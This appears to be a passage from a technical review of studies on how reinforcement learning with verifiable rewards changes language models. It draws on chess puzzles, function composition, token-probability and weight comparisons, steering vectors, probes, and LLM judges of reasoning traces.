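In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced the whole training pipeline in chess. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. The main reinforcement learning runs used four of these sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

SFT used 33,000 puzzles with reasoning traces made of chess moves instead of words. Each trace was a search tree of several possible continuations, which the researchers had sampled from a pretrained model. The answer after each trace was the line that a chess engine rated best. In the GRPO stage, the model received a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the puzzle's solution.

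Pass@1 kept rising with more training in all the runs. Pass@16 also rose in the smallest of the four models, but in the larger ones it stayed almost flat or fell slightly. To find out why, the researchers estimated the probability that a 50-million-parameter model assigned to every legal move in each puzzle position, averaging over 128 sampled traces. They then tracked these probabilities through 750 steps of GRPO.

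On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of a correct move already in the model's top three. Two other changes became more common on harder puzzles. Sometimes a correct move with a probability below 5% rose into the top three, and sometimes the correct move stayed outside the top three while the most probable wrong move became more likely. In one very hard puzzle, a correct move that had started with almost no probability became the most probable, but a wrong move kept a substantial probability.

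The 5% threshold is generous. A move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in 16 tries about 48% of the time, and in 128 tries more than 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues allow the starting model hundreds of tries, so by their standard many such moves would count as already available. But a puzzle may require several correct moves in a row, so a complete solution can be much rarer than its first move.

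These changes can cancel out in pass@16, as a made-up example with three puzzles shows:

| Change during training | Success per try | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred correct move becomes more likely | 30% → 90% | 99.7% → 100% |
| A rare correct move becomes more likely | 3% → 10% | 39% → 81% |
| A wrong move crowds out the correct one | 5% → 0.5% | 56% → 8% |
| Average | 12.7% → 33.5% | 65% → 63% |

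Most of the gain in pass@1 comes from the easy puzzle, which can add almost nothing to pass@16. Pass@16 rises on one hard puzzle and falls on the other, so the average stays almost flat.

Rewarding correct moves can make a wrong move more likely. If every rollout for a puzzle fails, GRPO gets no signal from that puzzle, and the model's preferences there change only as a side effect of training on others. About 70% of the training puzzles came from the two easiest of five levels. A preference for an obvious attacking move may well earn reward on those puzzles and then carry over to harder positions where it fails. A similar cause could explain Yang's finding that trained models settle on the same wrong answer to some mathematics problems.

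Shen and colleagues also tested whether training had simply sharpened the model's move probabilities, as if by raising them all to the same power and rescaling. The best-fitting power was 1.35, and applying it to the starting model removed only 17% of the difference between the two models' move probabilities. Uniform sharpening of moves therefore describes GRPO's effect poorly. This result doesn't rule out sharpening of complete responses, which Karan and Du approximate, because that can change how first moves rank by probability.

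### Wider search, but not deeper

Because the traces consist of moves, a program can reconstruct the search tree in each one. Shen and colleagues did this for two models, with 20 million and 50 million parameters. During GRPO, the trees became wider, with more alternatives at each position, but no deeper. The models generated better moves for their own side and, to a lesser extent, better replies for the opponent. They also returned more often to lines they had already explored, which departs from the strict order of the SFT examples.

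The traces included the correct move more often, and the model more often chose the best of the moves it had considered, so both the trace factor and the answer factor seem to have improved. Looking far ahead remained difficult, and even after 1,000 steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's traces contained a correct line four moves deep, counting both players' moves.

Pretraining and SFT influenced the range of solutions more than GRPO did. For the larger models, additional pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on GRPO. SFT on traces also gave these models a higher pass@16 than SFT on answers alone, but a lower pass@1. These results agree with Matsutani and colleagues' finding that SFT adds solution paths and reinforcement learning removes them.

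### Composing known functions

The macros in the grammar compress steps that the model already knows. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to chain known steps that it has never had to combine. They used 25 functions that transform strings. For example, if one function removes repeated letters and another reverses the string, applying them in that order to "hello" gives "helo" and then "oleh".

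They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and first taught it each function separately by rejection fine-tuning. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, and the fine-tuning examples left out their definitions, so the model had to remember what each one did. Next came reinforcement learning with DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards unanimous groups. The test problems combined functions that this second stage had not used. Accuracy was:

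| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained only on single functions got about 90% of them right. If it had applied them one after the other, it would have solved about 81% of the pairs (0.9²), so unreliable single steps can't be the main reason it failed. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, by contrast, more reliable steps make long sequences possible.

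Classifying the responses to three-function problems with a language model gave the same result. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of the responses ignored the composition, and over a third misread its structure. Afterwards, none ignored it, and the most common failure was a mistake within a single function.

On problems with one or two functions, the starting model's pass@k caught up with the trained model's as k grew, as in the results of Yue and colleagues. But on harder problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 points at k = 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found no new abilities because they trained and tested on problems that the starting model could already solve.

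However, the starting model may have been unusually bad at composition. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had surely seen nested functions in code, but the first stage then trained it on about 116,000 examples in which it had to apply one function and stop. Reinforcement learning on pairs may have partly undone that habit. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise a similar objection, that a large pretrained model may already have patterns of composition that the reward could amplify.

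A test on Countdown, the number puzzle from Gandhi's experiments, suggests that the model learned something fairly general. The model had learned to combine two numbers but had no reinforcement learning on Countdown. Reinforcement learning on the string task, with both single functions and pairs, raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. Reinforcement learning on single functions alone raised it to only about 20%, and a model without the basic Countdown skill failed completely.

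### When composition does not appear

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a contrary result. They used arithmetic on 11 relabeled numbers, in which results wrap around as on a clock. In some problems, the model has to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it is given the result and has to find the starting number. One method works forward through the operations, and another works backward from the end.

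They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems of two to five steps, with traces that used one or both methods, and then ran GRPO on problems of six to nine steps. Accuracy on the longer problems was:

| Method in the SFT traces | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both methods learned within about 40 training steps to apply each one to the problems it suited. After that, it made fewer and fewer mistakes in carrying them out. The models that could use only one method never learned the other. The one that worked backward improved from 38.9% to 96.0% at finding starting numbers but made no progress on the other type of problem.

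A further test used GRPO to train models on chains of three to five problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Accuracy rose substantially if SFT had included chains of two, but otherwise did not rise at all, even though the models could solve each problem separately.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues note the tension with Yuan's result but do not resolve it. The reward signal may explain the difference. Yuan's models trained on pairs, which the starting model could sometimes solve, while Krishnamurthy's models started with chains of at least three. There are also only 11 possible answers, so a guess is right about 9% of the time. A model that almost never completes a chain would receive most of its rewards for lucky guesses, from which it would learn nothing about chaining. Repeating the experiment with chains of two in the GRPO stage, but not in SFT, would be useful.

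Other experiments also indicate that the training problems have to require composition. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on data-structure operations, such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations hardly helped with sequences of mixed operations, but training on sequences improved both. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed when a problem required two together.

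### Whether a new combination is new reasoning

A procedure can reasonably count as new if the model practically never used it before, now reuses it on different problems, and can solve problems with it that were previously out of reach. The macros in the grammar and the circuits meet this standard. Requiring new basic steps would exclude much of what people call new reasoning, since most mathematical proofs are made of familiar steps, just as every macro in the grammar is made of rules from the pretraining data. Counting every unfamiliar sequence of steps would be too lenient, because any model produces one when it solves a new problem.

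As a defender of the sharpening view could point out, the pretrained model must have given each macro some small probability, or GRPO could never have found it. But a complete solution can need several macros, and the probability of using all of them can be far smaller. Suppose a model uses a macro 1% of the time when one is available, and each macro saves one step. A level 2 problem needs one macro, so the model will sometimes succeed during training. A level 5 problem needs four, and the chance of using all four is about 1 in 100 million. If training on the easier problems raises the 1% to 50%, that chance rises to about 6%, even though the model has never sampled a solution to a level 5 problem. The theorem of Ni and colleagues treats each question separately, so it doesn't cover this kind of learning from one problem to another.

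The gains are smaller when the structure of the solution changes. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents Countdown solutions as trees of operations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training, and puzzles whose solutions had new tree shapes. They learned to solve balanced trees such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable when the complicated part was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

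Reinforcement learning has so far produced little or no improvement on problems that need a different kind of solution. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects, and after reinforcement learning it could combine skills it had practiced separately. But its success rate stayed near zero on cases with qualitatively different motion, such as special repeating paths. *OMEGA* reports the same for mathematics problems that require a new strategy, and the model trained on circuits never discovered absorption.

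### From small tasks to large models

The token limits that helped these small models are unusual in ordinary training. They made the familiar solution impossible on harder grammar and circuit problems, so the reward favored replacing several steps with one. Developers of reasoning models usually allow thousands of tokens, and traces often get longer during training, so there is much less pressure to combine steps. Any new procedures these models learn may be of a different kind.

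A long string or a complete chess line is also much harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer. Pretraining has already exposed large models to many shortcuts and combinations, so reinforcement learning may have less to add, or its additions may be harder to recognize.

The chess models had at most 1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and each puzzle had a single accepted solution. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores after GRPO and faster improvement during it. This result supports their account of how pretraining affects reinforcement learning, but they did not test whether reinforcement learning makes rare correct steps common in mathematics, as it did with rare correct moves in chess.

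The best evidence from larger models concerns composition. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. The bakery problem could lead to another that begins with its 18 remaining rolls. The study compares reinforcement learning on ordinary problems with reinforcement learning on joined pairs, and tests both on chains of three:

| Model size | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on pairs |
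|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Training on pairs clearly helps models of all four sizes solve longer chains. But the models trained on ordinary problems already solved 40% to 70% of these chains, whereas Yuan's model trained on single functions solved almost none of its three-function problems. So in the larger models, training on pairs made an existing ability more reliable, and the result does not show that reinforcement learning created that ability.

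## Where the change sits in the text and inside the network

Most of the evidence so far comes from counting solved problems. Researchers who have both the starting model and the trained one can also compare their next-token probabilities, weights, and activations on the same text. These comparisons also work on large pretrained models, where no program can check whether a reasoning step is new.

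### Most token probabilities barely change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained directly from it with reinforcement learning, one using GRPO and the other DAPO. DAPO constrains training less than GRPO because it has a higher upper clip limit and no drift penalty.

The trained models first answered problems from AIME 2024. Meng and colleagues then fed each finished response to both the trained model and the starting model and compared their probabilities for the next token at every position. Both models read the same text up to that point, so any difference comes from the weights. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

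JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P and Q are the two models' probabilities, M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M) over tokens drawn from P. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and about 0.69 if they have no token in common. If a choice between two words shifts from 90:10 to 10:90, the divergence is 0.37, while a shift from 50:50 to 60:40 gives 0.005.

The difference from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the GRPO model. SFT on the same base model caused large differences at many more positions, so fine-tuning does not always produce sparse changes.

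On average, the models differed most at the start of a response, where the general approach takes shape. The difference rose slightly again at the end, where the answer appears. The changed positions often held function words, words that connect steps of reasoning, and some pieces of equations, while digits and operators mostly appeared where little had changed. However, the word alone does not reliably show whether a position changed. "The" was among the most frequent words at changed positions, yet the models agreed at most of its occurrences.

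Few of the new choices had been unlikely before training. Where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's most likely token had been among the starting model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for GRPO. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the starting model, and almost none of GRPO's did. At the token level, this looks like sharpening, though Meng and colleagues note that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens could still matter for reasoning.

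### Exchanging tokens between the models

A change in probability might not affect the answer, so Meng and colleagues tested its effect by swapping tokens. In one version, the starting model generates the response, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold. The starting model then continues. The other version reverses the roles. The table shows how many swaps it took to bring the generating model's accuracy on AIME 2024 close to the other model's, not counting swaps that left the token unchanged.

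| Model that writes | Source of swapped tokens | Swaps per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GRPO model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → above 25% |
| Starting model | DAPO model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → above 44% |
| GRPO model | Starting model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
| DAPO model | Starting model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → below 8.5% |

If the trained model chooses every token on which the two models clearly disagree, the mixture is bound to behave much like the trained model, so some recovery is expected. The more informative result is that few swaps are enough, which also means that the many tiny shifts in probability elsewhere contribute little. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gain doesn't depend on a single word.

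A response can be very improbable even when each of its tokens is plausible, as with the grammar problems that need several macros. If the starting model had a 0.3 probability of making each of the 38 swapped choices, it would make all of them about once in 10²⁰ tries. The gap in ability is much smaller than that, because many other wordings would also lead to the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, used a simpler rule. They used the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model.

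With 256 tries per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the starting model 61.6%. Only the mixture's lead over the trained model is statistically supported. The result still suggests that the loss of solvable problems in many pass@k curves is partly avoidable, because the mixture keeps most of the gain in accuracy without that loss. Because the mixture has to run both models for every token, it is more useful for diagnosing the loss than for fixing it.

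Meng and colleagues also gave some tokens more weight during training, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Extra weight on the tokens whose probabilities were changing most raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 42.5% to 45.1%. Extra weight on the tokens whose probabilities were changing least raised it to 44.9%, so this experiment adds little evidence that a few critical tokens drive the improvement.

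### How one word can redirect a solution

Each token a language model generates becomes input for the tokens that follow, so one different token can alter the rest of a response even if the model chooses later tokens in the same way it did before reinforcement learning.

Suppose a model has begun the bakery problem with the mistake "4 + 12 = 16". It then writes "So" 90% of the time and "Wait" 10% of the time. It corrects the mistake in 80% of cases after "Wait" and in none after "So", which makes 8% of cases overall. If training swaps the two probabilities, the model corrects the mistake in 72% of cases, even though its success rate after "Wait" is still 80%.

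Such effects can nearly double the length of a response. Zhang's starting model averaged 3,248 tokens per response, and the trained model averaged 6,504. The mixture of the two averaged 6,217, even though the starting model wrote 96% of the tokens.

Every response from the mixture began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. When Zhang and colleagues forced the starting model to begin with this word and changed nothing else, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. The size of this effect is uncertain, because "Alright, I" raised accuracy only to 11.6%, and repeated runs of the unmodified model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%. Swaps after the opening added another 5.2 points. Using the starting model's own most likely token at those later positions instead brought accuracy to only 14.7%, so less randomness there accounts for little of the benefit.

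Writing "Wait" more often does not by itself make the model more accurate, though the bakery example might suggest that it does. The trained model used the word about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the starting model. But when a fixed rule made the starting model write "Wait" in place of formulaic section headings, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. The rule made the model pause whether or not there was anything to check.

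Zhang and colleagues also examined successful mixed responses to problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the swaps that changed the text were ordinary wording changes, and only about 2% were openings or pauses such as "Wait". The trained model may be better at recognizing when its reasoning has gone wrong, or it may have learned which phrasings tend to lead to good continuations, but the swaps can't distinguish between these explanations.

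### Small changes in the weights

A weight matrix in a large model holds millions of numbers. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, asked how much of the change in each matrix a model needs. They subtracted the starting weights from the trained weights and used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to split the difference into simple pieces:

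ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of a weight matrix's change during training detects one pattern, v, in the layer's input and adds one pattern, u, to its output, with strength σ. For each matrix, only the strongest piece was kept, scaled up to the size of the whole change, and added to the starting model. On average, the resulting model had 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy.

The paper calls this 99% of the gain, but the figure is the rebuilt model's accuracy divided by the trained model's, which is a more generous measure. If training raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, a rebuilt model that scores 79.2% has 99% of the trained model's accuracy but only 92% of the gain. One direction per matrix is enough if amplified, but training also moved the weights in many other directions. In the DAPO example, the strongest direction made up only 19% of the change by size, so the researchers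 had to amplify it about fivefold.

These directions are stable enough to extrapolate, even when reinforcement learning follows SFT. Cai, Cao and colleagues started one run from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was already fine-tuned on R1's traces. After 40% of its reinforcement learning, the model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024. They then extended the strongest components linearly from that point and reached 67.5%, close to the fully trained model's 68.8%.

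They also report an average change of 0.01 in the size of the weights for DAPO and 10.75 for SFT. The SFT run used a learning rate ten times as high, which explains part of the gap. Another likely reason is that SFT trains the model on someone else's text, while reinforcement learning uses text the model wrote itself. Distillation on a model's own samples, with a teacher's guidance, changed the weights by 1.46, compared with 21.24 for distillation on another model's text. But those two figures come from different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

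*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and GRPO using the same school-level mathematics questions and the same starting model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which had already undergone some RLVR. SFT used traces from DeepSeek-R1. It changed the weights and token probabilities more than GRPO did, and it also raised the MATH-500 score more and lowered the GSM8K score more. However, SFT needed a learning rate 50 times as high to work well, and GRPO became unstable at higher rates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate.

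SFT and GRPO both changed the query and key matrices most. These matrices determine how strongly the network attends to each earlier token. The matrices that determine what information it takes from those tokens changed less. Rajani and colleagues suggest that training may redirect attention without changing what information passes between tokens. But when they restricted SFT to the query and key matrices, accuracy on MATH-500 fell below the starting model's. They did not try this with GRPO.

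These measurements don't imply that the reasoning changed little. If two tokens are nearly tied, with probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%, a shift of only 0.2 in the difference between their scores reverses them. A model that always picks the most probable token then writes the other one, and the rest of the response depends on it. But a large change in the weights may have no effect. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights but leaves the network's outputs exactly the same.

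### Triggering the trained model's habits in the starting model

If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use procedures it already has, an outside signal should be able to trigger those procedures in the starting model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction with nine pairs of models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

They first sorted the sentences in each trained model's traces into 5 to 15 categories according to the activations behind them. For each category, they then looked for a steering vector, a list of numbers that, when added to the base model's activations, makes it more likely to continue with that kind of sentence. In the combined system, the base model writes the response. Wherever the two models would choose different tokens, the program uses the trained model's activations to select a category and adds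 that category's vector, with a small extra network setting the strength.

Three of the trained models came from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Their results on MATH-500 were:

| Trained model | Training | Base model | Base model with steering | Trained model | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
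| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on R1 traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gain for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning and 11% for the four trained only with SFT. For QwQ-32B, it recovered about 20%. The choice of vector mattered, since in two of the models trained only with reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain, vectors from randomly chosen categories recovered 20–28%, and random vectors made the base model worse.

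These few vectors cannot contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, so the base model must supply most of the skill needed to carry out each step. But the trained model processes every token and determines when and how to intervene. Recognizing when to check a result may require a good understanding of the problem, and in the combined system that understanding comes from the trained model.

The low figure for QwQ-32B is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does after SFT. Venhoff and colleagues steered the base model, so the part they failed to recover includes everything that SFT had added. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, they would have to steer the model produced by SFT. They also acknowledge that their search for vectors may work less well for models trained with SFT.

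Steering can also raise a score without improving reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a fixed set of internal features across 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic operators, formula delimiters and breaks between steps.

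Steering the starting model by adding these features raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked from 5.0% to 19.2%. GRPO had raised it to 17.5%. The share of correct answers regardless of marking changed much less in both cases, so steering had mainly reproduced a change in formatting, like the one that resulted from Chaudhry's format reward.

Training for a further 2,000 steps did more, raising accuracy regardless of marking from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a group of features that the model needed for arithmetic. Removing these features sharply reduced accuracy, but adding them to a starting model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. Better arithmetic therefore seems harder than better formatting to produce this way. They measured the changes in features at the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning,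 so their results are a weak guide to what happens during the later reasoning steps.

### Whether the network detects errors any better

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes in the middle of the reasoning. They examined 13 checkpoints, 200 steps apart, from the RLVR training of the instruction-tuned model OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% at the first checkpoint to 61.3% at the last.

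They took problems that the model had solved and planted an error in an early step. They either added 3 to a number, swapped the operator, or rescaled the result. The model then wrote the rest of the solution. In the bakery problem, adding 3 might turn "4 × 12 = 48" into "7 × 12 = 84", and the next step would start from 84.

A probe, here a linear classifier, then predicted from the network's activations whether a solution contained a planted error. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a random solution with an error as more likely to contain one than a random solution without. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For errors of the first kind, with activations taken at a number in the step after the error, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend. It was similarly flat for the other two kinds of error.

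On solutions without errors, a second probe for distinguishing early checkpoints from late ones scored 0.93 at the answer token but close to chance at the reasoning tokens. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes the model's output but not its thinking.

The second probe is the better evidence for this. It shows that the method can detect a change when there is one, and that any change at the reasoning tokens was too small or subtle for it to detect. But the researchers first reduced the activations from 2,048 dimensions to their 256 main directions of variation, so the probe would have missed a change outside those directions. It also doesn't show what changed at the answer token, which could be formatting, confidence or the way the network arrives at the answer.

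The first checkpoint is also a problem because it came after 200 steps of RLVR. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the feature strengthening in their model happened in the first 50 steps. If OLMo changed as early, the comparison missed most of the change. OLMo also improved by only 3.3 points between the first and last checkpoints, so even if all of that improvement came from better reasoning, there was little to detect.

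The error signal also had little room to improve. Bangera and Gupta repeated the test with more examples at every layer for five of the checkpoints, and the average score peaked at 0.983, so the network already carried almost all the information needed to detect these errors. It could still get better at using that information, for example by going back to correct the mistake. How often each checkpoint repaired the planted error would measure this more directly, and their procedure already records it.

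The main probe read the activations at a number, and Meng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes the probabilities least at digits and operators. The arithmetic at those tokens could therefore stay stable while the reasoning changes at the words where the model chooses its next step. In the invented example with "So" and "Wait", a probe at the number 16 could detect the mistake equally well before and after training, while the share of mistakes that the model corrects rises from 8% to 72%.

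## Whether the written reasoning becomes more correct

A probe can detect an error in a network's activations, but measuring how often the model writes errors requires checking its traces. Yue and colleagues checked some by hand for a few dozen problems. Most later studies use another language model to judge the traces, so their results depend on how well that model detects mistakes.

### Counting only sound solutions

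Wen, Liu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, changed pass@k so that lucky answers no longer count. Their measure, CoT-Pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k responses has both a correct answer and a correct trace, meaning one that is logically accurate and complete. If d of n responses meet both conditions, the estimate is

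1 − C(n−d, k) / C(n, k)

In the earlier example with five responses, two correct answers and k = 2, the estimate of pass@2 was 0.70. If one of the two correct answers comes from a flawed trace, d is 1 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.40.

Their theorem gives the average advantage of correct and incorrect traces under GRPO. Let p be the share of traces that are correct, α the probability of a right answer after a correct trace, and β the probability of a right answer after an incorrect one. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

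correct traces: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

incorrect traces: −p(α − β) / σ

With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the average advantage is +0.97 for correct traces and −0.24 for incorrect ones. The earlier formula for features of a trace applies here with correctness as the feature, so training makes correct traces more common on average as long as α exceeds β.

The signs reverse if β exceeds α. Correct traces can have a low α if they are long and often hit the token limit, or if the model's final answer doesn't match the conclusion of its reasoning, as happens with some models when they answer questions about images. Incorrect traces can have a high β if the answer is easy to guess or if the model learned an invalid shortcut in pretraining that still gives the right answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts exist and that GRPO would reinforce them.

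They tested the measure on the base model Qwen2.5-32B and on DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from that base model by reinforcement learning without SFT. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew and sometimes overtook the trained one. On CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the base model's training data. The other three benchmarks support the claim much less. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model already found sound solutions within a few tries, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. A later version of the paper extends the claim to programming.

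The base model sometimes reaches a correct answer by luck, through faulty reasoning. One AIME problem concerns a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola and its diagonals crossing at the origin. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square and placed the crossing point away from the origin, yet arrived at the correct answer, 480. Another problem is to count the rectangles inside a regular 12-sided polygon. The model counted 630 pairs of lines, many of which form no rectangle, then halved the total and got the correct answer, 315.

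### How reliable the judge is

The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a fairly small reasoning model. It reviewed each trace three times, each time listing the errors and then giving a verdict. Wen and colleagues report results for traces with at least one favorable verdict, a majority, or all three. If the judge wrongly accepted a flawed trace 30% of the time and its verdicts were independent, it would accept the trace all three times in only 2.7% of cases. But the same model reading the same text will probably miss the same error repeatedly, which would make that rate higher. Wen and colleagues also checked verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems.

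*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested this procedure by planting errors in traces and in final answers separately, keeping the original prompt, the three verdicts and the rules for combining them. Corrupting the trace hardly changed how often any of the judges accepted a solution. Their verdicts depended mainly on whether the trace agreed with the answer, and the original judge accepted most wrong answers. In another test, a larger token budget raised pass@64 by more than 50 points, but CoT-Pass@64 equaled pass@64 at every budget, so requiring a correct trace had excluded nothing.

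The judge must have been stricter in the AIME experiments and rejected many of the base model's solutions, because otherwise CoT-Pass@k would have looked like pass@k there too. It may detect a misguided approach, such as treating a rhombus as a square, more easily than one altered number in a good solution. Its prompt also lists missing steps and incomplete justification as faults, so it may reject a solution that is short but right. CoT-Pass@k could then rise just because the trained model writes out more of its working. The AIME result is reasonable evidence that training made solutions more complete and coherent, but weaker evidence that it made individual steps more accurate.

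*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) uses a more formal method, in which GPT-4o translates each response into first-order logic and sorts the errors into categories. This defines errors more explicitly, but GPT-4o could fix a mistake in the response or introduce a new one while translating.

### Correct answers improve faster than correct traces

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training, starting from Qwen2.5-32B and using about 17,000 questions, and tracked the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning traces. This share had stayed roughly constant in the smaller model that Ding and colleagues trained.

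In this run, however, the share rose from the start, both on questions the base model had solved at least once in 64 tries and on those it had never solved. One possible reason is that sound steps help with many questions, while an error that happens to give the right answer on one question rarely does so on another, so training on other questions favors the sound steps. The two studies also used different judges, model sizes and training data. Running both judges on the same traces would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judging.

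The model's accuracy improved faster than its reasoning. After 180 steps, it answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of these responses still contained flawed reasoning. Since GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is correct, this flawed reasoning can become rarer only as a side effect of training on other questions.

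### Questions on which the reasoning stays flawed

The theorem gives GRPO nothing to reinforce on a question for which the model hardly ever writes a correct trace. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied questions of this kind. They trained two base models and one instruction-tuned model on mathematics with GRPO and looked at the hard questions, which the starting model got right less than 10% of the time. They call a question unlearnable if the model received at least one reward for it during training but still succeeded in less than 10% of 32 tries at the end. To reduce noise, they counted a question as learnable or unlearnable only if three training runs agreed:

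| Starting model | Learnable | Unlearnable | No reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

These are shares of the hard questions, and the remainder had mixed results across runs.

A shortage of successes to learn from does not seem to explain why the model failed to learn some questions. When Chen and colleagues reused earlier successes so that each group of eight contained exactly one, the learnable questions still improved, though more slowly, while the unlearnable ones did not. Relaxing the clipping, removing the drift penalty, sampling groups of 64 and running SFT on correct solutions from another model also failed to close the gap between the two.

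GPT-5-mini then graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 for 100 questions of each kind, using only responses with correct answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B's reasoning scored highest on easy questions, lower on learnable ones and lowest on unlearnable ones. During training, its quality rose substantially on learnable questions, mostly early on, but stayed low on many unlearnable ones. Training only on easy and learnable questions didn't improve the reasoning on unlearnable ones either.

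One of their examples asks for the volume of a three-dimensional region in which no coordinate is negative. The model describes the region as a flat square, gives two of its corners negative coordinates, and calculates an area of 256. It then multiplies by 1/8, supposedly to convert the area into a volume, and gets 32, the right answer.

Low grades on unlearnable questions are partly to be expected, because only correct answers are graded. Suppose a model reaches the answer by luck 3% of the time and finds a sound solution 1% of the time. Then only a quarter of its correct answers are sound. If training raises the rate of sound solutions to 60%, about 95% of its correct answers are sound, even though lucky answers are as common as before. The grades therefore don't explain why a question is unlearnable, but they do show that many rewards on these questions go to bad reasoning, which partly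 explains why extra successes helped so little.

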